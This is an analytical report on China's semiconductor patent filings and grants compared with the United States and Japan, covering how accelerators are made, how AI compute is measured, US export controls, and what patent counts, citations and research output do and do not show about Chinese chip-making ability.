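# Chinese semiconductor patents and chip-making capacity as limits on Chinese AI

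## Patents, chip factories and AI computing power: the background

China's patent office receives more applications than any other (1.8 million in 2024, compared with about 600,000 in the United States), and China also leads in semiconductor filings. Yet Chinese factories make only a small share of the world's accelerators, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, but it does not provide the machines, materials and experience needed to manufacture it by the million. Since 2019, the US government has restricted China's access to several of the machines and materials needed to make accelerators.

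### The life of a patent

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to carry it out, and ends with claims that define what the applicant wants to own. The *Patent Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), available in English from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, sets out what happens next. The patent office does a preliminary check of an application for an invention patent, then publishes it 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks.

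A published application must still pass examination before it becomes a patent. Examination normally happens only if the applicant requests it, and the application lapses if the applicant doesn't do so within three years of filing. The examiner compares the invention with what the public already knows, in China or abroad. To pass, the invention must be new, have practical use and show what the law calls inventiveness, a clear advance over existing technology. If the examiner finds no ground for rejection, the patent office grants a patent that can last 20 years from the filing date.

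These delays affect every patent count. As of December 2026, most applications filed since mid-2025 are still secret, and many published applications will never become patents. The Chinese office rejected 29.6% of the applications it finished processing in 2024, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, though applicants can contest a rejection.

China also grants utility models, which cover only the shape or structure of a product. A new clamp for holding a silicon wafer might qualify, but a new way of etching the wafer cannot. Utility models last ten years and require a smaller advance than invention patents, and the office grants them after the preliminary check alone. An applicant may file for both rights on the same day and give up the utility model once the invention patent is granted. *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*,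 a law review article, traces most of China's low-quality patents to utility models. Since January 20, 2024, examiners have had to screen utility models for a manifest lack of inventiveness, but this still falls far short of a full examination.

Chinese applicants filed 3.2 million utility models in 2024, so a count that combines them with invention patents makes China's total nearly three times as large. WIPO counts the two separately. The American term "utility patent" is easy to confuse with "utility model", but it means an ordinary invention patent.

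Patents are territorial, so a company that wants protection in China, Japan and the United States needs a grant from each country's office. It can file separately in each, or start with a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which has 159 member states. According to WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026), a patent office searches for earlier technology, and WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the first filing. At about 30 months, the applicant must pursue the application with national or regional offices and pay their fees. Only those offices grant patents, so a PCT application shows only that the applicant thought an invention might be worth protecting abroad.

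Because one invention can produce many filings, analysts often count patent families instead. A family consists of all the applications, in any country, that protect the same invention, so a memory maker that files for one invention in Beijing, Washington, Tokyo and Seoul has made four applications but created one family. Counting families avoids this duplication, but the data lag by up to three years. Analysts must also choose whether to count by patent office or by the applicant's home country. A Japanese toolmaker's application in Beijing adds to China's total if they count by office and to Japan's if they count by home country.

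### Making an accelerator

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of those multiplications at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the main parts of an accelerator in a 2026 study of Huawei's chips. A logic die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it stores the data and feeds it to the logic die. The stages of production are design, the manufacture of each component, and packaging.

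Designers work out the circuits with specialised software and send the finished layout to a factory. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips but owns no factory to make them. Its main Chinese counterpart is the telecommunications company Huawei, whose accelerators are called Ascend. Cambricon, a specialist firm in Beijing, and T-Head, the chip subsidiary of the internet company Alibaba, also design accelerators. Many Chinese companies compete in this field. When the Chinese AI company SenseTime released a model on November 17, 2026, more than ten domestic chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). Companies can announce a chip months before mass production. T-Head presented its Zhenwu V900 in September 2026 and planned to start mass production in the first quarter of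 2027, according to Zhang's *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026).

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the logic dies. It coats a bare silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto the film, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more of it. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into dies. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced logic dies, and SMIC is China's leading foundry. The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

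Transistor density depends heavily on the wavelength of light used to print the chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength prints coarser lines. A foundry can make finer patterns with DUV by printing a single layer in several passes, called multipatterning, but this slows production and creates more chances for error. Those errors lower the yield, the share of dies that work. The yield falls most for large dies, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect, and accelerator dies are among the largest that the industry makes.

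HBM comes from different factories. A memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then thins and stacks them and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the business. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is very good at conventional memory, but no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume as of late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT has supplied small quantities of a recent generation, HBM3E, to T-Head and Cambricon for testing. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling that generation in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

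Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks, which sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Thousands of short connections in the interposer let data move much faster than it can with ordinary memory on a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because one bad joint can ruin a package full of working silicon. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging for many of Nvidia's accelerators, while Huawei relies on manufacturing partners.

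### Measuring computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice (their utilisation), and the length of the training run.

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have controlled exports of some trained models. Poor software or slow links between chips can reduce utilisation. At 20%, the same run takes 290 days, as long as it would with half the chips at 40%.

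Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides a chip's peak eight-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 accelerators, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's peak speed, so two of them equal about one H100-equivalent.

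The conversion to H100-equivalents compares chips' arithmetic performance fairly but leaves out nearly everything else, including memory, the connections between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. A Chinese cluster and an American one with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore not be equally useful for training.

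### Binding constraints

Suppose a company has logic dies for 1,000 accelerators and memory for 300. It can make 300 accelerators. If its foundry doubles the supply of logic dies, the company still makes 300 and has a larger pile of unused silicon. If its memory supplier delivers enough for another 100, output rises to 400. Memory is the binding constraint: more of it raises output, while more of the other inputs does not. With enough packaging capacity and no losses,

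output = min(accelerators the logic can supply, accelerators the memory can supply).

Packaging losses reduce output further. If one package in ten fails, the original 300 sets of parts yield 270 working accelerators. Once the company has memory for more than 1,000 accelerators, logic becomes the scarce part, and further investment in memory does not increase output.

Real production is less rigid than this, because designers can change which components a chip uses. Epoch AI infers that Huawei built one version of its Ascend 950 around slower, more plentiful memory and kept its scarce HBM for a version that needs the speed. Companies can also draw on stockpiles to cover a shortage for a while.

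Observers disagree about which input limits China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to the foundry, where 15 chip designers compete for a limited supply of 7-nanometre-class wafers. Both could be right, for different companies or different months. But if memory is the limit, a new SMIC production line adds no accelerators until CXMT or another supplier delivers more HBM.

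Chips are one input to an AI model, along with data, electricity, money and skilled researchers. A shortage of chips holds a developer back only to the extent that more chips would have let it build a better model.

### US export controls, 2019 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls, which it first applied to individual companies. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending US technology to a listed company. This restricted Huawei's purchases of components and design software, but foreign factories could still make its chips. In May 2020 BIS restricted that too by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with US technology. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American equipment, so TSMC could no longer make chips for Huawei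 without a US licence. The change limited the manufacture of Huawei's logic dies but left its ability to design them largely intact.

SMIC was added to the list in December 2020, but listed companies can still receive some US exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that SMIC needed no licence for technology at 14 nanometres and above, and that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

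In October 2022 BIS shifted the focus of its controls from companies to technologies. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment that China could use to make its own advanced chips. The limits on accelerators depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed without reducing computing speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on H800s.

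In October 2023, BIS responded by revising its rule to cover chips based on their total processing performance and their performance density, which is roughly performance per unit of silicon area. A slower link no longer exempted a fast chip, so the new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less arithmetic power but still has fast memory. BIS also tightened the equipment rules and made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foundries abroad, which extended controls on manufacturing to companies other than Huawei.

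Export controls left memory largely unrestricted until December 2024, when BIS restricted sales of HBM to China. It also extended the foreign direct product rule, so the controls covered Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. The package also restricted equipment for making advanced DRAM and for advanced packaging, added controls related to multipatterning, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. CXMT was not among them, and the Congressional Research Service reported that it could still buy American chip-making equipment as of September 2025. Chinese companies also had more than two years after the October 2022 rule to buy foreign HBM before the HBM restrictions, and Huawei built up a stockpile that still supplied part of its production in 2026.

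## How many semiconductor patents China files and is granted, beside the United States and Japan

China's patent office handles more than twice as many semiconductor applications as the US office. China's lead is much smaller in international applications, where it is roughly level with Japan. Inventors in China ranked fifth in semiconductor patents granted by the US office in 2022. These results differ because some are counted by patent office and others by home country, and because Chinese applicants file most of their inventions only in China.

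### Semiconductor applications by patent office

The most widely reported figures come from *Semiconductor patent applications up 22% globally to 81,000 a year* (2024), a press release from the British intellectual property law firm Mathys & Squire. It counts applications by patent office. For the year to March 31, 2024, it lists 46,591 semiconductor applications in China, up 42% from 32,840 the year before, and 21,269 in the United States, up 9%. The world total rose 22%, from 66,416 to 80,892, and China accounted for 95% of the increase.

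The firm probably counted applications that patent offices published during the year, many of them filed in 2022, although its release describes them as filed during the year. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and the firm released its figures less than seven months after the period ended. If more Chinese applicants asked for early publication, the count would rise even without an increase in filings.

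The 42% rise also started from a low point. In an earlier edition, *Semiconductor patents rise by 59% in five years* (2023), Mathys & Squire counted 37,865 Chinese applications in the year to September 2022. That year shares six months with the year to March 2023, so if the firm searched the same way both times, it counted about 5,000 fewer applications for October 2022 to March 2023 than for the same months a year earlier. Applications rose 23%, or about 15% a year, from the year to September 2022 to the year to March 2024.

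The world total looks too low. Subtracting China and the United States leaves only about 13,000 applications for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Europe and the rest of the world. Taiwan alone could account for half of them. According to *2022 Trend analysis and comparisons on Taiwan invention patent applications* (2023), by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, semiconductors made up 14.5% of Taiwan's invention applications in 2022. Figures from Taiwan's patent office, TIPO, show about 46,600 applications in 2024 from domestic applicants and the five largest foreign groups. If the share was still 14.5%, roughly 6,800 of those were for semiconductors.

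Japan and South Korea would more than account for the rest. WIPO figures imply that Japan's office received about 300,000 applications in all fields in 2023 and South Korea's about 243,000. Semiconductors make up about 2.8% of all applications in China by Mathys & Squire's count. The same share would give about 8,300 semiconductor applications in Japan and 6,800 in South Korea, though the true shares may be higher because both countries have large chip industries. Adding Taiwan brings the total to nearly 22,000, not counting European applications.

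The firm's ranking of applicants raises similar doubts. Its 2023 edition puts TSMC first with 4,793 semiconductor applications, but lists only 209 for the leading American company, Applied Materials. WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026) lists 638 international applications from Applied Materials in 2023. That figure covers all fields and a slightly later period, but the company's main business is chip-making equipment.

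Mathys & Squire credits WIPO for its data but doesn't define its search. The search most likely covered Chinese and American records well and other countries' records poorly, so China's apparent 58% share of the world total is unreliable. The ratio of 2.2 Chinese applications to each American one is probably more reliable, because it doesn't depend on other countries' records.

Even that ratio compares filings at two patent offices, and both totals include applications from abroad. Foreign applicants filed 152,610 of the 1,927,500 invention applications that China's office received in 2025, or 8%, according to the National Law Review. Japanese applicants filed 43,802 and American applicants 36,743. These figures cover all technologies, and the foreign share could be higher in semiconductors, where companies from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States own much of the leading technology.

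The American patent office receives a far larger share of its applications from foreign applicants than the Chinese office does. WIPO's figures for 2024 imply that US residents filed about 270,000 of the American office's 603,194 applications in all fields, or 45%. A comparison of the two offices therefore compares mostly Chinese inventions with a mixture of American, Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and other inventions.

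### How one invention becomes three patents or five applications

Suppose a Japanese equipment maker invents a better way to etch narrow trenches in silicon. It applies for a patent in Japan, then uses one PCT application to seek protection in China, the United States, South Korea and Europe. A few years later, the Japanese, Chinese and American offices have granted patents, while the other two are still examining the application.

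The company now has one patent family, three granted patents and five applications, not counting the PCT application. All of these are Japanese if counted by the company's home country. If they are counted by patent office, Japan and China each have one application and one grant, although the invention came from Japan.

Now suppose a Chinese company makes five smaller inventions and files each one only in China. It also has five applications, so the two companies tie in a count of applications by home country. The Chinese company leads by five to one in patent families but has no PCT applications or American patents.

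According to WIPO, 96.7% of patent families from China in 2020–2022 were filed at only one patent office, so the choice of measure affects China's position far more than Japan's.

### International semiconductor applications

WIPO published 9,521 semiconductor applications under the PCT in 2025, 6.1% more than in 2024. Among the ten largest fields, only digital communication grew as fast. The increase mostly made up for a fall the year before, and the 2025 total was only 1% above the 9,413 of 2023. International applications worldwide grew far less than the 42% that Mathys & Squire found at China's office.

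The PCT review doesn't break the semiconductor total down by country, but it does include an index of how much each country specialises in the field. The index compares the share of semiconductors in a country's own international applications with their share in the world's:

index = log (country's semiconductor share ÷ world semiconductor share).

Semiconductors make up about 6.7% of Japan's international patent applications, 4.0% of China's and 3.3% of the United States', compared with 3.6% worldwide. These estimates are based on scores that compare each country's semiconductor share with the world's: 0.269 for Japan, 0.050 for China and −0.037 for the United States. They treat the scores as base-10 logarithms, which fits WIPO's totals for digital communication, so the three countries' shares are 1.86, 1.12 and 0.92 times the world share, respectively.

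Applying those shares to each country's international applications gives about 3,100 semiconductor applications from Japan in 2025, 2,900 from China and 1,700 from the United States. These estimates assume that the applications WIPO published came from the same mix of countries as those it received. The gap between Japan and China is too small to show which leads, but both are clearly ahead of the United States.

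Patents granted in the United States give a different order. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *USPTO utility patents granted in semiconductors, by selected country or economy* (2024), from a US government agency, covers grants in 2022 and assigns them by where the inventors live:

| Inventors' location | US semiconductor patents, 2022 | Share of that location's US patents |
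|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,674 | 2.6% |
| Taiwan | 3,262 | 27.7% |
| Japan | 3,077 | 6.7% |
| South Korea | 2,723 | 12.3% |
| China | 2,165 | 7.8% |

American inventors received less than a quarter of the patents, despite having a home advantage at the US patent office, as Chinese inventors do at China's. Comparing Japan with China is fairer because both are filing abroad, and Japan received 42% more patents than China. Most of these patents came from applications made before 2022, because examination takes time, so the table is little guide to how many inventions Chinese companies have tried to protect in the United States since then.

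Chinese semiconductor patent applications in Europe rose by more than 30% in 2025, according to *China Rises to 3rd Place in European Patent Applications in 2025* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The figure is based on applicants' home country. Without a total, this growth rate doesn't show whether China has passed Japan or the United States in semiconductors. Across all technologies, Chinese applicants filed 22,031 European applications in 2025, 9.7% more than in 2024. The European Patent Office (EPO) reports that this put China ahead of Japan for the first time, behind only the United States and Germany.

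Taiwan's patent office (TIPO) is also useful for comparing foreign applicants because semiconductors are its largest field. According to TIPO, Japanese applicants filed 12,307 applications there across all fields in 2024, American applicants 6,817, and Chinese applicants 3,472, which was 8.8% fewer than in 2023. Political tension may partly explain the low Chinese total, since a Chinese company could have less reason than a Japanese one to seek protection in Taiwan.

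### The main applicants

China's largest international applicant in semiconductors is probably BOE, which makes display panels. WIPO published 1,946 of its applications in 2025, and 36% of them, or about 700, were in semiconductors. That is about a quarter of the estimated Chinese total. The semiconductor field includes solar cells and the transistors and light-emitting layers in screens, so many of these applications may have little to do with processors or memory.

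Huawei filed more international patent applications than any other company, with 7,523 published in 2025, but only 2.6% of them, or about 200, were in semiconductors. More than half concerned digital communication. SMIC, China's leading foundry, and CXMT, its leading DRAM maker, are not among the 50 largest business applicants, the smallest of which had 443 applications. The Beijing Superstring Academy of Memory Technology, a research institute, had 67 applications in 2025, down from 93 the year before.

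Toolmakers are much more prominent in the United States and Japan. Applied Materials had 951 international applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2023. Its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron had 609, up from 337. Japan's list also includes Sony Semiconductor Solutions, which makes image sensors, with 757, and the materials company Resonac, with 481. These totals cover all fields, but chips are the main business of all these companies except Resonac, whose business includes materials for making them.

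Some important companies barely appear in this ranking. Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, had 3,227 international applications, but most concerned communications and only about 150 were in semiconductors. TSMC, the world's leading foundry, is not among the 50 largest applicants, although Mathys & Squire ranks it first. Taiwan does not belong to the PCT, and companies there generally apply directly to patent offices in the countries where they want protection, so a ranking of international applications omits much of TSMC's work.

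### China's lead across all technologies

Semiconductors are a small part of China's patenting. According to WIPO's country profile, they are not among the five largest fields for Chinese applicants, and the fifth, machine tools, accounts for only 4.4% of applications. China's overall totals alone are therefore weak evidence about chips, but they show when its lead emerged and on which measures.

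Applicants in China filed 1.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025, compared with 489,766 from the United States and 466,301 from Japan, according to WIPO figures reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). Japan's total rose 11% in a year while the American total fell 2%, so the two totals are now close. The table lists these totals with WIPO's other measures.

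| All technologies | Counts by | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications worldwide, 2025 | Home country | 1.9 million | 489,766 | 466,301 |
| Applications received, 2024 | Patent office | 1.8 million | 603,194 | 306,855 |
| PCT applications, 2025 | Home country | 73,718 | 52,617 | 47,922 |
| Applications abroad, 2024 | Home country | 123,714 | 231,536 | 181,963 |
| Patents granted, 2024 | Patent office | 1,044,777 | 319,815 | 200,284 |
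| Patents in force, 2024 | Patent office | 5.7 million | 3.5 million | 2.1 million |

China first took the lead in applications filed at its own patent office. Japan's office received more applications than the US office from 1968 until 2005. China's office passed Japan's in 2010 and the US office in 2011, according to WIPO, and has also granted the most patents since 2015. These dates are for all technologies, and China may have taken the lead in semiconductors earlier or later. Mathys & Squire counted twice as many semiconductor applications in China as in the United States in the year to September 2022.

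China took the lead in international patent applications later, in 2019. NDTV reported that China filed 58,990 applications that year under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) and the United States filed 57,840. The United States had led since the treaty began operating in 1978. China's annual filings have since grown by a quarter, while American filings have fallen by 9%.

China still trails both countries in patent applications abroad, including those filed directly with foreign offices and those filed through the PCT. Its total grew 3.6-fold between 2014 and 2024. In 2024 it rose 2.8%, while Japan's fell 2.0% and America's fell 4.7%. At those rates, China would pass both countries in about eight years, but one year of data is weak evidence for a trend that long.

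Chinese applicants seek patents abroad for relatively few of their inventions, so their filings are concentrated at home. In 2025 China filed one international (PCT) application for every 23 patent applications its residents had filed at home the year before, compared with about one for every four in Japan and one for every five in the United States. WIPO considers China's high share of domestic-only applications unsurprising because Chinese companies have a very large home market to protect.

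WIPO's counts of patent families show the same contrast. Chinese applicants created about 165,800 families in 2008, compared with 300,200 for Japanese applicants. By 2022 the figures were about 1.5 million for China, nearly 70% of the world total, and 175,800 for Japan. But China had only 12.4% of the families in 2020–2021 that included at least one application outside the applicant's own country, behind the United States with 20.6% and Japan with 18%.

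### The fall in Chinese grants in 2025

China's patent office, CNIPA, granted 971,930 invention patents in 2025, 7% fewer than the 1,044,777 it granted in 2024. These figures come from *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics*, an article by the American patent lawyer Wininger. Utility model grants fell 27%, from 2.0 million to 1.5 million.

Applications for invention patents rose 5.4% in 2025, while grants fell. Both can happen because grants lag applications, by 15.5 months in China according to WIPO. Many of the patents granted in 2025 began as applications in 2023 and 2024. Applications were also rising then, so a shortage of them cannot easily explain the fall in grants. The patent office more likely approved a smaller share of applications or took longer to decide.

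The office gave no reason. Wininger suggests that the fall in grants may reflect the office's campaign against "irregular" applications, meaning those that do not come from genuine inventive work. These made up roughly 10% of all filings in 2025. If examiners now reject more of them, or press applicants to withdraw them, grants would fall even as applications increased.

He also points to the new examination of utility models. That fits the steep fall in utility model grants, which had already dropped by 25% in 2023 and 4% in 2024. It does not directly explain why the office granted fewer invention patents, which it already examined in full. According to the National Law Review, utility model applications also fell, by 17% to 2.6 million. Invention applications grew in 2025, but a count that included utility models would show Chinese patenting shrinking.

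The 7% fall covers all technologies, and semiconductor grants may have changed differently. It also barely affects China's position, since its patent office still granted about three times as many patents as the US office had in 2024, and nearly five times as many as Japan's.

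## What a lead in patents does and does not show about chip-making ability

China's patent totals would show that the country is close to leading in chips only if the applications correspond to real inventions, the inventions are valuable and concern the parts of chip-making in which China is behind, and factories can run the patented methods at a high yield. Each of these assumptions is partly true. The one about factories is the weakest, because an inventor can patent a manufacturing method without having run it in production.

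### Subsidies and irregular filings

For years, Chinese companies had reasons to file patents besides protecting inventions. They could earn cash bonuses, subsidies and a lower rate of corporate income tax, according to ChinaPower's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Rice Business' *A New Way To Interpret China's Patent Boom* explains that firms and local governments also often earned rewards for meeting patent volume targets. If a subsidy exceeds the cost of filing, a company can profit from an application even when the invention is worthless.

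The patent office has since tried to remove these incentives. In 2022 it called for cutting financial rewards for patents by at least 25 percentage points a year and ending them by 2025. Its campaign against irregular applications targets near-duplicates of the same invention, made-up experimental data, text randomly generated by computer, and inventions that the applicant plainly lacked the means to develop.

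China's patent office investigated 597,000 irregular applications in 2024, down from 815,000 in 2021, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The 2024 figure is about 10.2% of all applications filed that year, if the total includes utility models and designs. If every irregular application had been for an invention patent, they would make up about a third of invention patent applications. Wininger's January 2026 figure of roughly 10% for 2025 probably repeats the 10.2% estimate.

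None of these figures is specific to semiconductors, but they show roughly how much junk filings could matter. Removing a tenth of the 46,591 Chinese semiconductor applications that Mathys & Squire counted leaves about 41,900, and removing a third leaves about 31,000, still well above the American office's 21,269. Irregular filings alone therefore don't explain China's lead. But they are only the most blatant low-quality applications, and an honest application can still describe a trivial improvement.

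### Filing abroad and renewal

An applicant's willingness to pay for patent protection abroad is some evidence of an invention's value. In 2021, Chinese applicants filed 7.3% of their applications abroad, compared with 48.6% for American applicants and 46.1% for Japanese ones, according to ChinaPower. China also had fewer triadic patents, which are filed for the same invention in the United States, Japan and Europe. In 2020 it had 5,897, compared with 13,040 for the United States and 17,469 for Japan.

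Owners must pay regular fees to keep patents in force, and they tend to drop the ones that earn nothing. Between 2007 and 2015, Chinese patents lasted seven years on average, American patents ten and German patents twelve.

Chinese applicants show the same preference for filing at home in radio chips made from gallium nitride, a material common in radar. Semiconductor Today's *China comprises majority of new RF GaN patent families in Q2/2026* reports that they created more than 70 of the roughly 110 new patent families that quarter and mostly sought protection only in China.

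Foreign filing is an imperfect measure of value, because a toolmaker that sells only to Chinese factories gains little from an American patent, however good its invention. The low Chinese share is therefore better evidence of limited business abroad than of poor engineering.

China's patent office classed 2.29 million patents as "high-value" at the end of 2025, a little under half of the invention patents in force, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. But a patent can qualify simply by belonging to a strategic industry such as semiconductors, so the label is little help in judging the quality of chip patents.

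### Citations

Another way to judge a patent is to count the later patents that cite it, but applicants can inflate that count by citing themselves. ITIF, an American technology think tank, describes a 2019 study in which Philipp Böing and Elisabeth Müller examined citations to international applications. In 2001, Chinese applications received 36% as many citations as those from other countries, and by 2009 they received 152% as many. But 71.6% of the growth came from applicants citing their own patents. Over the same period, citations from foreign applicants fell from 45% of the level for other countries' applications to 30%.

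Choung and Koo (2023) therefore left out self-citations in *China's dream for chip supremacy*. They studied 952 patents that the US office granted between 2017 and 2021 in one narrow field, the thin-film transistor circuits that switch a display's pixels on and off. They chose this field because China's share of its patents had grown quickly, from 6.8% in 2012 to 63.3% in 2019. For example, of two patents from the same day in January 2017, Mitsubishi Electric's had three citations from other companies and scored 3, while BOE's had one citation, from BOE itself, and scored 0.

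Japanese patents averaged 1.56 outside citations, South Korean 1.22, Taiwanese 0.95, Chinese 0.80 and American 0.75. More than half of the 952 patents had none, so Choung and Koo used a regression model suited to counts with many zeros. They also adjusted for each patent's age and its numbers of claims, inventors and owners. The coefficient for Chinese ownership was −0.558, which means a Chinese patent would be expected to receive 57% as many citations as a similar patent from elsewhere (e^(−0.558) ≈ 0.57). A Japanese patent would be expected to receive 2.2 times as many as a Chinese one, and a South Korean patent 1.6 times as many.

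China's differences from Taiwan and the United States were not statistically significant. The sample included only 12 American patents, too few to settle how China compares with the United States. Choung and Koo wanted to measure influence beyond China's borders, but they excluded only citations by the same company, so their measure still includes citations from other Chinese companies.

A low patent citation count is also poor evidence that a country can't manufacture. Choung and Koo describe China as a new display powerhouse whose competition has hurt LG Display and Samsung Display. Chinese companies built their display industry while their patents drew fewer citations than Japanese and South Korean ones.

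In research summarised by Rice Business, Haiyang Li and Zhijing Zhu scored the quality of more than 5 million US patents from 1983 to 2017 by their citations, the number of patent offices where the owner filed, and the breadth of their influence. China was closing the gap with the leaders in only two of 22 manufacturing sectors, one of which was computers, electronics and optical products. That sector includes phones and telecommunications equipment as well as chips, so the progress may come more from companies like Huawei than from chip factories.

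In *Competitive Analysis of AI Chip and Photolithography Technologies Based on Patent Analysis*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied patents in AI chips and lithography, the fields that matter most for accelerators. Between 1990 and 2023, China was a major source of applications and inventors in both fields, but it was not among the leaders in patent value, and its companies were not among the leading applicants.

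### Narrower patents

Citations take years to accumulate, and Chinese patents contain few of them. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, worked from the text of the patents instead. They took every application for an invention patent in China from 1985 to 2019 and used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two abstracts, x and y, is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

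similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|).

"Automobile" and "electric vehicle" score 0.93, while "horse carriage" and "electric vehicle" score 0.90. This 0.03 gap is large because scores for pairs of patents typically vary by only about 0.01.

Boeing and colleagues then calculated the direction in which the meaning of new patents was moving. They treated an older patent as important if it lay close to that direction, since later inventors had apparently followed it. This score predicted a company's productivity and output better than citations did.

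By this measure, the average Chinese patent became less important over time. Patents also became narrower, drawing less on ideas from related technologies. The number of breakthroughs still rose every year, though more slowly since the mid-2000s. The average can therefore fall while the number of good patents grows, if the number of weak ones grows faster.

Other researchers have found similar slowdowns in the United States too. Boeing and colleagues measured influence on later patents in China, so their scores don't show how Chinese inventions compare with American ones. Their data end in 2019, three years before the patent office began to phase out financial rewards.

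### Research papers, foreign science and investors

China looks much stronger in published research. *The state of global chip research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Chinese authors contributed to 34% of them and American authors to 15%. Among the most-cited 10% of articles, the shares were 50% and 22%.

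These figures imply that about 15% of each country's articles reached the top tenth (10% × 50 ÷ 34 for China and 10% × 22 ÷ 15 for the United States), well above the world rate of 10%. Chinese chip research is therefore both plentiful and often highly cited. But China's lead over the United States in highly cited work comes entirely from publishing more. The average American article had more citations, 17.6 compared with 14.8, according to a table from VIF, an Indian think tank that used the same data.

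The same table shows that a country's published research reveals little about its factories. Taiwan produced 3% of the articles, with an average of 10 citations, yet TSMC makes the world's most advanced logic dies there. Much of the industry's important work happens inside companies, and ETO leaves it out. Several of the most-cited articles concern graphene and other materials a few atoms thick, which are far from being used in today's production lines.

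Chinese inventors also rely less on foreign science than they used to. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents and searched for their scientific phrases in earlier research papers. In 2000, Chinese papers supplied 1% of the matches and American papers 32%. By 2025, Chinese papers supplied 26% and American papers 17%. China's share passed the American share in 2021, and by 2025 it was also larger for semiconductor patents.

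Much of the older research behind these patents is American. Among phrases more than ten years old when the inventor applied for a patent, 41% first appeared in American papers and only 3% in Chinese ones. Among newer phrases, 46% first appeared in Chinese papers and 12% in American ones.

A phrase that a patent shares with an earlier paper shows that the idea had already appeared in print, but not that the inventor learned it there or that the invention is any good. Boeing and colleagues also found that domestic knowledge overtook foreign knowledge as an influence on Chinese patents during the same decades that those patents grew narrower. Self-reliance in science doesn't guarantee high-quality invention, and a chipmaker that no longer needs American papers may still need Dutch lithography machines.

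Share prices provide some evidence that Chinese AI patents have value. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of listed companies' patents from how share prices moved when the patents became public. In both countries, investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents. The premium was smaller for AI hardware than for software-intensive fields such as machine learning.

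This premium compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, so it doesn't show that they match American ones. American patents were worth more in absolute terms, which Fang and colleagues attribute to larger markets and companies. The study does give some reason to take China's state-funded research seriously, because private Chinese companies cited AI patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned companies more often than those from other private companies.

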